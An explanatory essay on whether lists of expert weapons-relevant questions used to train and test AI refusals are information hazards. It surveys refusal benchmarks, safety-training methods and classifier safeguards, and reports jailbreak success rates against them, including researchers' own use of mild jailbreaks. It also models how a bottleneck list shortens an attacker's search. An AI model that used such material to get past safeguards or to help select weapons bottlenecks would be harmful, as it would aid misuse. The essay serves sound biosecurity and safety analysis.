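# Are Lists of Expert Weapons-Relevant Questions Information Hazards?

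## What is a question set, and what is an information hazard?

A prompt set is a collection of questions or requests for an AI model, with or without answers attached. AI companies use prompt sets to train models to refuse to help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and to test whether the training worked. Crude questions are not enough, because a model that refuses anyone who uses the word "bomb" may still help a user who writes like a graduate student with a stalled experiment. Developers therefore ask experts to write the questions that an expert or a capable attacker would ask. Researchers disagree about whether to publish these lists. Some would publish them, since training a model to refuse doesn't require dangerous answers. Others think that a good enough list of questions would itself help an attacker, and would share it only with people they have vetted.

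### What prompt sets are for

To teach a model to refuse, developers use refusal data, which are examples that show the model which requests to decline and how. In the simplest format, each example pairs a request with the reply the developer wants. If the request is dangerous, that reply is a refusal, so nobody has to write the dangerous answer, though some training methods use other formats.

Testing refusal works in much the same way. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 biology prompts to 52 models. A model should decline 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and answer the other 144, which are included so that a model that refuses everything does not get a perfect score. Unless the developer's own filter blocks the reply, three AI graders vote on whether it contains the substantive content the user asked for. They do not check accuracy, so a confident but entirely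 wrong answer counts as a failure to refuse, just as a correct one does. The older and broader *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) is simpler, with 939 questions that a model should always decline or rebut.

Testing what a model knows requires an answer key, unlike refusal training or refusal testing, because the score comes from comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists knowledge benchmarks separately from "safeguard evaluations" in its taxonomy of biological safety evaluations. Developers run both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of the developer xAI, which describes an in-house set of benign and restricted queries and a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

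The same questions can be used to test both refusal and knowledge. Marshall and colleagues plan to score how accurate and actionable a model's replies are when it fails to refuse. Such scoring requires correct answers or an expert judge, which makes the refusal test more like a knowledge test.

Neither kind of test measures uplift, which is how much a source of help raises someone's chance of success compared with working without it. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, stress that uplift is relative, so a model that accurately repeats what a search engine would have found provides little of it unless the model is much faster. Researchers measure uplift with a controlled study in which one group works with the model and another works without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a study with novices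 at a laboratory bench, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). According to Marshall and colleagues' summary, the trial found no statistically significant uplift overall and some signs of it on individual steps. The trial could have missed a real effect because so many people in both groups failed to complete the whole task.

### Data, ideas and attention

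The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the term "information hazard" its usual definition, which is any risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". This is broad enough to cover a railway timetable, since a pickpocket can use one to find crowded trains. The paper catalogues ways in which knowledge can hurt people, but expressly leaves open how serious they are and how they compare with the benefits. Calling something an information hazard is therefore not, by itself, a reason to withhold it.

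Most information has some conceivable harmful use, so biosecurity researchers at the research organisation RAND wanted a narrower definition than Bostrom's. Their *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) singles out the "information hazard of concern", which someone could misuse with little or no modification and with broad consequences for public health, agriculture or national security. A list of expert questions seems to meet Bostrom's definition fairly easily, but it is much less clear whether it would meet RAND's, because a reader with only the questions still has most of the work to do.

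Bostrom distinguished several forms in which hazardous information can pass between people, and three of them are relevant to lists of questions. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a recipe or a genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is using fission to make a bomb. A well-prepared team that has the idea can work out the rest, and proof that something is possible may be enough to prompt others to try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something, even if it is already known.

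Attention hazards are the least intuitive of these and probably the most important for lists of questions. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker faces what Bostrom calls "a vast search task" in finding the one most likely to succeed. Anyone who publicly singles out the few most promising has done part of that search, even if all of them have been available in libraries for decades. Defenders are prone to doing this because their job is to find the worst weaknesses and concentrate on them.

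*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and built its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. Both got a sign from an adversary that biological weapons were worth having, but no information about how to make them.

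### A thief's questions about a museum

Suppose a retired head of museum security writes down twelve questions a thief would want answered, and fills in the answers for one museum. One question is when the night guards change over, and the answer is ten past two. Another is which entrance has no camera, and the answer is the loading bay. The completed list is a serious data hazard for that museum, but it is no use against any other, and it goes out of date when the manager changes the rota.

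Without the answers, most of the questions reveal almost nothing, because they would occur to anyone who has seen a film about a robbery. But one is about who may move a painting without a second signature. A reader who had always thought art theft meant beating the alarm may realise that paintings leave museums all the time with couriers, and that exploiting the paperwork could be easier than breaking in. That makes the question an idea hazard even without its answer. The choice of the twelve questions is also an attention hazard, because a museum has thousands of features that might matter to a thief, and the retired security chief has picked out the ones that do. The same twelve questions from a schoolchild would be much less informative, because a reader would have no reason to trust the selection.

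Questions can also reveal information after their answers are removed. For example, "How long does the sensor on the east skylight take to reset after a power cut?" reveals that the skylight has a sensor and that a power cut disturbs it. To guard against this kind of leak, *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical prompt set, replaced restricted entities, materials and operating parameters with abstract placeholders in public descriptions of its scenarios.

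Finally, an author could sort the bare questions into the order in which a thief would need them. The buyer comes first, then the painting, then the building, because a famous painting is nearly impossible to sell and a thief who starts with the alarm may spend months on something nobody will take. Sorting adds no facts about the museum, so the data hazard stays the same, but the idea hazard grows because the reader now has the outline of a whole theft. If the author also marks the questions on which most attempts fail, the attention hazard grows too. Unlike the answers, this outline would work for almost any museum and would remain useful after the guard rota changed.

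### What makes one hazard worse than another

How much any of these versions matters depends on what the reader could have found anyway. Lewis and colleagues, who brought Bostrom's notion to biology, started from the test that information is high-risk only if it gives a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. People in AI policy usually call this added risk "marginal risk". If a retired burglar's memoir already contains the same twelve questions in the same order, printing them again adds little beyond some extra attention.

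Marginal risk is easier to define than to measure. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They concluded that existing research was not good enough to estimate this risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. There is little reason to expect the marginal risk of question lists to be easier to measure.

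Lewis and colleagues also compare a harmful project to a puzzle. A single piece is of little use while many others are missing, and the most hazardous pieces to reveal are the ones that are hardest to discover. A bottleneck is a step hard enough to stop most people who attempt the whole task, and help with it benefits an attacker more than help with any other step. Sometimes the missing piece is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, calls it critical to turning the theoretical suggestions of AI tools into working biotechnology. In the museum example, tacit knowledge includes knowing how to take an old canvas off its frame without cracking the paint, which a thief would not learn from a list.

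The likely readers matter too. If the only plausible attackers are few and highly skilled, Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing things that are easy to discover, because such attackers know them already or soon will. If there are many unskilled attackers, most may never reach even an easy insight alone.

Their case studies show how hard it is to weigh the risks and benefits of publishing. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mouse virus had killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone would modify smallpox in the same way, while some experts thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on new drugs. Ten years later a US government advisory board recommended against publishing two studies of how bird flu might spread among mammals. Defenders of the research replied that health authorities needed to know which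 mutations to watch for.

In 2013 the discoverers of botulinum toxin H, which looked like a new form of the toxin, withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. This severely limited the number of groups who could look for a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the organism, their results contradicted the original findings, including the finding that antitoxins didn't work. Based on such cases, Lewis and colleagues prefer whatever form of disclosure most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones, which may be full publication, secrecy or something in between.

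### The two views

The first argument for publishing lists of weapons-relevant questions is that a prompt set made to test refusal can leave out the answers, which are what an attacker lacks. Anyone skilled enough to use the answers would already have thought of the questions, while less skilled people, who may find the questions new, would still lack materials, money and tacit knowledge. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) defends releasing its adversarial biology prompts partly by arguing that they describe properties already documented elsewhere. It accepts that some risk remains, but considers it justified because public tools already allow attackers to exploit the weakness it measured, while defenders have no matching capability.

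Secrecy also has drawbacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, openness makes results more credible and lets other researchers repeat and compare studies. A small developer that cannot obtain good questions may release a model without testing it on them.

People who favour withholding question sets accept that the sets contain no answers, but argue that attackers lack more than answers. Experts spend years learning which problems in their field are trivial and which ones defeat people, and an ordered list of questions passes that judgement to readers without the same experience. Sensible test design adds to the worry. Ackerman and colleagues discarded questions that were easy to answer without AI, since these make poor tests of uplift, so the remaining list leans towards information that is hard to find. They published the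 upper levels of their scheme, which they thought added nothing substantial to the open literature, but restricted the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because an attacker might use it as a step-by-step "blueprint".

This case is stronger because publication is irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that a developer can release a closed model later but can never withdraw an open one. A published list of questions can't be withdrawn either, which favours waiting when nobody is sure how hazardous the list is. Lewis and colleagues also treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

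Such a list is of little use to an expert or a complete novice. The disagreement is mostly about readers in between, who have enough training to act on an answer but not enough to know what to ask. There is little evidence on how many of these readers have bad intentions, or on how much time a list would save those who do.

Authors who withhold a list from the public can still share it through gated access, which means releasing it only to people or organisations they have checked. Marshall and colleagues offer their data on request to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. When they discuss giving verified scientists access to a model's restricted answers, they note that it is possible to confirm who somebody is and where they work, but much harder to confirm what they intend. Checks on people who request a list of questions have the same weakness.

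## Does teaching a model to refuse require dangerous answers?

The case for publishing question lists relies on the claim that a developer needs only the questions to teach a model to refuse. This is true of the simplest training methods. Other methods need dangerous text, but a model can often write it, so the experts who write the questions don't have to.

### Pairing requests with refusals

The simplest way to use refusal data, which is to train a model further on pairs of a request *x* and a desired reply *y*, is called supervised fine-tuning. It adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce a "loss", a number that is high when the model is unlikely to give the desired replies:

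$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to request *x*, and the expectation is an average over the set of examples, D. If every *y* is a refusal or another safe reply, the calculation contains no dangerous answers.

Suppose a bakery runs an AI assistant and wants to keep its house loaf recipe secret. A customer asks how long the dough rises. For training, the baker pairs the question with the reply "I can't share that recipe, but any good sourdough book covers timing." If the assistant initially gives that reply a probability of 1 in 50, the loss is about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 1 in 2, the loss falls to about 0.7. Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same. Anyone who stole the training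 file would find the question and the refusal, but not the rising time.

This method works, but further training can weaken its effect. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. They then trained the models on another 10,000 ordinary examples to test whether the safe behaviour lasted. One of the models learned from *Do-Not-Answer* requests paired with stock refusals. An AI judge rated 49% of its replies to a separate set of harmful requests as harmful after the safety training, and 75% after the further ordinary training. When the training replies instead explained what was wrong with each request, the figures were 29% and 59%. In another experiment, a model learned a stock refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary unrelated sentence, which suggests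 that it was mostly memorising a phrase.

These gains came from better refusals, not from dangerous answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried two variants that put some of the model's own, possibly unsafe, output before the safe reply, to teach the model to change course partway through. With the explanatory replies, neither variant beat the plain version on any of the three models, and most of the results were clearly worse. The models that wrote the explanations tended to give stock refusals instead, so the researchers used mild jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, to get good explanations.

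### Preferring one answer to another

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on comparisons between two replies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each example contains a request *x*, a preferred reply *y_w* and a rejected reply *y_l*. For either reply, let Δ(*y*) measure how much more likely the model is to give it than a reference model is, on a logarithmic scale:

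$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss, averaged over all the examples, is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage of training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely.

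The DPO formula does not require the rejected reply to be harmful. But the direct way to make harmful answers less likely is to use one as the rejected reply, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes safety training with DPO this way. Comparing a curt refusal with a courteous one would mostly teach the model to be polite.

For the bakery, the preferred reply is the same refusal as before, and the rejected one might be "Eighteen hours in the fridge." At the start, the assistant and its frozen copy are identical, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β set to 1, the loss falls to about 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the rejected reply. The training file now contains the rising time. The example would also work if the rejected reply were a wrong guess, such as three hours, because the loss does not depend on whether the reply is true. But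 if the assistant has learned the recipe, many of its rejected replies will be correct.

A model usually writes these replies. For their DPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each request from the model they were training, and used two other models to score them for helpfulness and harm. They preferred a reply that was both safe and helpful, and rejected the most harmful one. If none of the 50 was harmful, they generally rejected an unhelpful reply instead. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar procedure that uses the replies with the highest and lowest safety scores on a five-point scale. The best must score above 3, but the worst need only score one point lower than the best, so some rejected replies may be fairly mild.

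Some evidence even suggests that a model learns safety best from its own replies. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on comparisons built in several ways from the same 10,000 prompts, then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. The safest models came from comparisons in which the model being trained had written both replies. Jailbreaks succeeded much more often when models were trained to prefer a stronger model's reply to their own. The researchers think this happens because replies from two different models are easy to tell apart by style, so the model learns style instead of safety. If they are right, there's little reason to ask experts to write dangerous answers for this kind of training.

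A model that already refuses most harmful requests is a harder case because it produces few harmful replies to reject. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports this problem with a Llama model and solves it by using a different, weakly aligned model to write the rejected replies. Either way, a developer who starts with only prompts can end up with a file of harmful answers, and publishing that file would be quite different from publishing the prompts.

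### Scoring answers against a written policy

A developer can also write down what the model may and may not say, and let another model apply the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the developer of ChatGPT did this for its early reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer:

1. OpenAI sorts its safety prompts into categories and shows a model each prompt together with the policy for its category. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
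2. A grader model that can see the policy filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, the grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Nobody has to write or label any answers, so the inputs are the prompts and the policy.

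OpenAI built on this method for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, stopped rewarding the model for making the right choice between complying and refusing, and scored the content of the answer instead. The reward for answer *i* is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where *s* runs from 0 for a serious policy violation to 1 for full compliance, and *h* measures helpfulness on the same scale. A detailed dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, and earn 0.1. A refusal that gives its reasons and suggests a safe alternative might earn 0.6.

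In a controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risk, a model trained this way was about as safe as one trained to refuse, and its safe answers were about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. The released models differed more. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of the older o3's, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

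A model may still give dangerous answers during this kind of training and receive low scores for them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used larger reasoning models as teachers for smaller ones and found that the teachers sometimes gave harmful answers to the training prompts. But these answers are by-products that a developer can delete after scoring.

The grader does have to recognise a dangerous answer. The test in OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing is whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", and a grader can't judge that in virology without knowing a good deal of virology. Training doesn't need an answer key to every prompt because it relies on the grader's own knowledge instead.

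It also makes good questions more valuable. Yuan and colleagues show o3 answering a neutrally worded technical request in full, then refusing a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. Correcting this requires training on realistic requests that give no sign of bad intent, which experts are best placed to write.

### Filters on requests and filters on answers

Many developers also place filters around the main model. These separate classifiers block conversations they flag as dangerous. An input filter checks the user's request, so its training data can consist of requests labelled harmful or harmless. An output filter checks the model's answer, so its training data must include harmful answers or something that resembles them.

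Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes both kinds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. They gave it to a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers filtered out accidental refusals and added variety through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks.

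Their output filter gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), so that it can stop an answer midway. Its training loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

In this formula, *t* is the text of the answer, *T* is its length in tokens, and *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The sum penalises the filter whenever its estimate from the first *T′* tokens disagrees with that label. The other term, weighted by λ, trains the filter to keep predicting ordinary text. Unlike the loss for supervised fine-tuning on refusals, this loss requires harmful answers in the data.

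No expert had to write those answers, but synthetic text can still be dangerous, because a capable model that never refuses may well give correct instructions. A filter could perhaps learn from answers with the right vocabulary but incorrect details, though Sharma and colleagues do not report testing this.

The researchers measured each filter's contribution using a sample of requests people had submitted while trying to break an earlier version of the system. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. All of these rates are probably low because many attackers had reworded the questions into more innocent ones. Still, most of the improvement came from the input filter, which reads only requests.

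Later versions make the distinction less clear. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request that prompted it. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The researchers used their standard input filter as the exchange classifier, without special training, because it worked well on whole exchanges. This suggests that a filter built to classify requests can learn much of what it needs to classify answers, although its training data came from the same kind of synthetic pipeline.

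The version that Anthropic designed for everyday use adds a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, and attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computing required. Anthropic trained the probe on complete exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, so its training did involve harmful answers.

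Testing the filters also required dangerous answers. Sharma and colleagues had the helpful-only model answer each target question and turned its answers into a checklist of key facts. A grader then judged whether an attack had succeeded by counting how many of those facts the attacker had obtained. A developer who trains only on requests may therefore still want reference answers to measure how much dangerous information gets through.

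### Methods that start from dangerous text

The remaining methods are meant to prevent a model from having dangerous knowledge or from using it. They require samples of that knowledge, and a list of questions can't replace them.

Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes training on a set of harmless examples and a set of harmful ones. The training aims to leave the model's activations unchanged on the harmless examples. On the harmful ones, it pushes the activations in a direction unrelated to their original one, to scramble the information they carry. The harmful examples may be answers or documents, but they must trigger the processing that the method is meant to disrupt.

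Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, for example by fine-tuning it on data that overwrites that knowledge. It typically uses a "forget set" of documents on the unwanted subject. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), people can often reverse unlearning with modest effort, and a model may infer the missing facts from related ones it retains.

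Filtering pretraining data acts earlier, by keeping the material out of the text from which a model first learns. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They had a language model extract characteristic terms from 24,453 documents in the forget set of WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. About 92% of the documents in the training collection contained fewer than two of these terms and passed automatically. The stricter version of the filter dropped the rest, while a milder version sent some of them for a further check by a classifier trained on 198,184 documents, including expert-labelled examples of the unwanted material.

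The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, and scored close to chance on one of the two tests of biological knowledge. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, although no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

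O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on false documents in place of the true ones. This still required the true documents, because a model made the false ones by rewriting the forget set with incorrect biology. Training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the knowledge test instead of lowering them.

The WMDP documents are a proxy for hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues call them fairly harmless, and researchers can apply for access to them. Even so, the team withheld its dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution. Releasing it could have created an attention hazard by showing which documents the filter had picked out of a very large public collection.

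### How far the claim holds

The table shows what each method needs. "Prompts" means requests of the kind a model should refuse or handle with care.

| Method | Prompts | Refusals | Harmful answers | Hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, or other safe replies | No | No |
| DPO | Yes | Usually, as the preferred reply | Often, but a model can write them | No |
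| Reinforcement learning with a policy grader | Yes | The model writes its own | None supplied, but some may arise in training | No |
| Input filter | Yes, with harmless requests for contrast | No | No | No |
| Output filter | Yes, if a model is to write the answers | No | Yes, but they can be synthetic | No |
| Circuit breaking | Not necessarily | No | Yes, unless documents take their place | Yes, unless answers take their place |
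| Unlearning | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Filtering pretraining data | No | No | No | Yes, to build the filter |

The claim that developers need only prompts holds fairly well for teaching a model to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts and safe replies, and reinforcement learning with a grader needs prompts and a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often uses harmful answers, but the developer can generate them privately. An expert who contributes questions doesn't have to contribute answers in any of these cases.

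Prompts alone are less adequate for the full range of safeguards against misuse than for refusal training. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that all its member companies mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers in their safety frameworks, but only some mentioned custom classifiers, data filtering or unlearning. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can rely heavily on refusals and filters. Prompts alone are least adequate for developers of open-weight models, who have more reason to remove the knowledge itself because users can switch off any filter and undo refusal training with some fine-tuning.

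All of this concerns what training requires, not whether the prompts themselves are safe to publish.

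## What can a reader learn from the questions alone?

As the museum example showed, a list of questions can reveal facts and point to weaknesses even without the answers. It can also help someone attempting a task notice what they have overlooked. How much an attacker gains depends on what they already know and on whether knowing where the difficulties are helps to overcome them.

### Facts that a question takes for granted

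A cheesemaker might ask an online forum, "I press the curd for six hours at 12 degrees, but the rind still cracks in the third week. Is it the humidity or the salt?" Before anyone replies, a reader has learned a pressing time and temperature, that the rind holds for at least two weeks, and that an experienced cheesemaker suspects humidity or salt.

Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, in *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976), defined a question's presupposition as a statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Is it the humidity or the salt?" presupposes that one of the two is to blame. The pressing time and the temperature are background. Someone preparing questions for publication can delete the background and keep the question, but to remove the presupposition they have to ask a different question, such as why rinds crack.

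Readers who trust a questioner usually accept what the question presupposes without argument, which philosophers of language call accommodation. This is one reason an expert's questions are more informative than a beginner's. A beginner who asks which yeast makes cheddar rise presupposes that some yeast does, which is false.

Questions about failed experiments contain a lot of this information. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory knowledge, relies on them. Seth Donoughe, one of the test's creators, describes their usual form in Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. A researcher explains which virus they have been growing, in which cells, under what conditions and for how long, describes what went wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. Such a question describes a method that nearly works, so a reader can learn more from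 it than from a request for instructions, which presupposes little beyond the task being possible.

This test's methods are not secret. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit that helped create the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that researchers use all of the test's techniques daily for beneficial work. SecureBio also excluded from the test a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

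Multiple-choice questions reveal more than open-ended ones, even without an answer key. Suppose an experiment could have failed for any of 64 equally likely reasons. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information, or six yes-or-no answers. If a question lists four equally plausible reasons, one of them correct, the reader needs only log₂ 4 = 2 more bits. The options have supplied the other four, and would supply more if some of the wrong ones were obviously wrong. SecureBio's questions work in either format, so an author of similar questions could withhold a good deal of information by removing the options as well as the answer key.

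### What the experts' choices reveal

The selection of questions can be informative even if each question is harmless on its own. For the Virology Capabilities Test, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited these, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. Each step improved the test and made the list a better guide to where people get stuck. SecureBio says the questions cover the problems where virologists think people are "most likely to fail without experienced guidance".

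The same test provides some reassurance. Virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, so a reader who had only the questions would rarely work out the answers unaided. (AI models have done considerably better.)

An expert's choice of subject can also be informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Anyone who knew how the experts chose the pathogens and saw the questions could reconstruct their shortlist. The shortlist might not contain any surprises, though, because governments already publish lists of dangerous pathogens.

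The questions experts choose are also a less reliable guide to what matters for a weapon than they appear. Test designers favour questions whose answers reviewers agree on, and contributors write about what they have worked on. Virologists who draw on ordinary research will tend to miss problems that arise only in making a weapon. A list that experts wrote specifically to imitate a capable attacker would be a better guide, and therefore more hazardous.

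### Finding 20 steps among 1,000

A simple calculation shows how much work selection can save. Suppose a project has 1,000 candidate steps, of which 20 are bottlenecks. Someone examines the steps in random order, recognises a bottleneck on sight, and stops after finding the twentieth. The bottlenecks divide the other 980 steps into 21 runs, which average about 47 steps each. The search covers every run except the last, so it takes about 1,000 − 47 = 953 checks on average, compared with 20 for someone who has a complete list of the bottlenecks.

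Now suppose that 15 of the bottlenecks are already public knowledge. The searcher has to find the other 5 among 985 steps. These 5 divide the same 980 ordinary steps into six runs of about 163, so the search still takes about 985 − 163 = 822 checks. In general, if *m* bottlenecks remain unknown, the average number of checks is:

$$E(m) = m + 980 \cdot \frac{m}{m+1}$$

| Bottlenecks the searcher still has to find | Average number of checks |
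|---|---|
| 20 | 953 |
| 10 | 901 |
| 5 | 822 |
| 2 | 655 |
| 1 | 491 |

Knowing three quarters of the bottlenecks from public sources therefore shortens the search by only about 14%. Nearly all of the list's value is in its least-known items, so an author can't show that a list is harmless by pointing out that most of it is in textbooks.

The calculation also applies to authors who want to remove a few items and publish the rest. Removing one of the 15 public bottlenecks doesn't help, because readers can find it elsewhere. Removing one obscure bottleneck leaves readers with 491 checks, about half of the original search, and removing all five obscure ones leaves them with 822. An author could in principle publish three quarters of the list and keep most of the protection. But the author would have to know which items are obscure, and a reader who has the rest may be able to guess what is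 missing.

The value of a question depends on what else the reader knows. Learning one bottleneck saves about three checks for someone who knows none, but learning the last one saves 491 for someone who already knows the other 19. A question that is harmless when published may therefore become valuable after other people publish theirs, and its author can't prevent this.

Several of the assumptions are unrealistic, and they do not all err in the same direction:

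- Real searchers don't proceed at random. They start with the likeliest places, so the list saves them less than the calculation implies.
- Few people recognise a bottleneck on sight. Someone who can't would learn little from a search of any length, and would gain more from the list, provided they trusted it.
- The searcher knows that there are exactly 20 bottlenecks. Otherwise they would have to examine all 1,000 steps to be sure of having found them all.
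- The project requires all 20. If any 15 were enough, an unaided search would take about 715 checks, and the most obscure items would matter much less.

The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to overcome a bottleneck after finding it. If each check takes an hour and each bottleneck takes 500 hours to overcome, the project takes about 10,950 hours without the list and 10,020 with it, a saving of less than 9%. If each bottleneck took only 10 hours to overcome, the list would save about 80%. The case for withholding a list is therefore much stronger when finding the bottlenecks takes most of the time.

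### Checking one's own progress

People can also use a list of questions to find gaps in their own knowledge. A first-time house buyer with a surveyor's list may realise that they never asked who is responsible for the drains, even though the list contains no facts about the house. The buyer can also put the questions to a builder to get some idea of whether the builder is competent, which is useful to anyone who manages specialists without being one.

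Lists like this may help even people who already know everything on them. A 2009 study found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals adopted the World Health Organization's checklist for surgical teams. A larger study in Ontario in 2014 found no significant improvement, so the size of the benefit is uncertain and probably depends on how people use the list.

Without an answer key, readers who test themselves on the questions can notice what they don't know, but not what they have wrong. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer will move on to the next question. The virologists' scores suggest that this would happen often, even to specialists. There seems to be no direct evidence on how much this kind of self-checking would help someone trying to build a weapon.

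### Al-Qaeda's 1999 memo

Some historical evidence suggests that expressing concern about a weapon can draw an adversary's attention to it. The best-known example is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent to the head of its military committee on 15 April 1999. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily people could make them. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, discovered the message among the group's files after buying two computers in Kabul.

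In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna think Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. Cohen, then the US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. They also report that George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack in 1995.

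The group may have wanted such weapons even earlier. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. These accounts are compatible with the memo, because a group that already wanted to kill on a large scale could still have learned from American warnings that biological weapons were worth trying. The memo is therefore better evidence that the warnings turned al-Qaeda toward biological weapons than that they made it want to kill on that scale.

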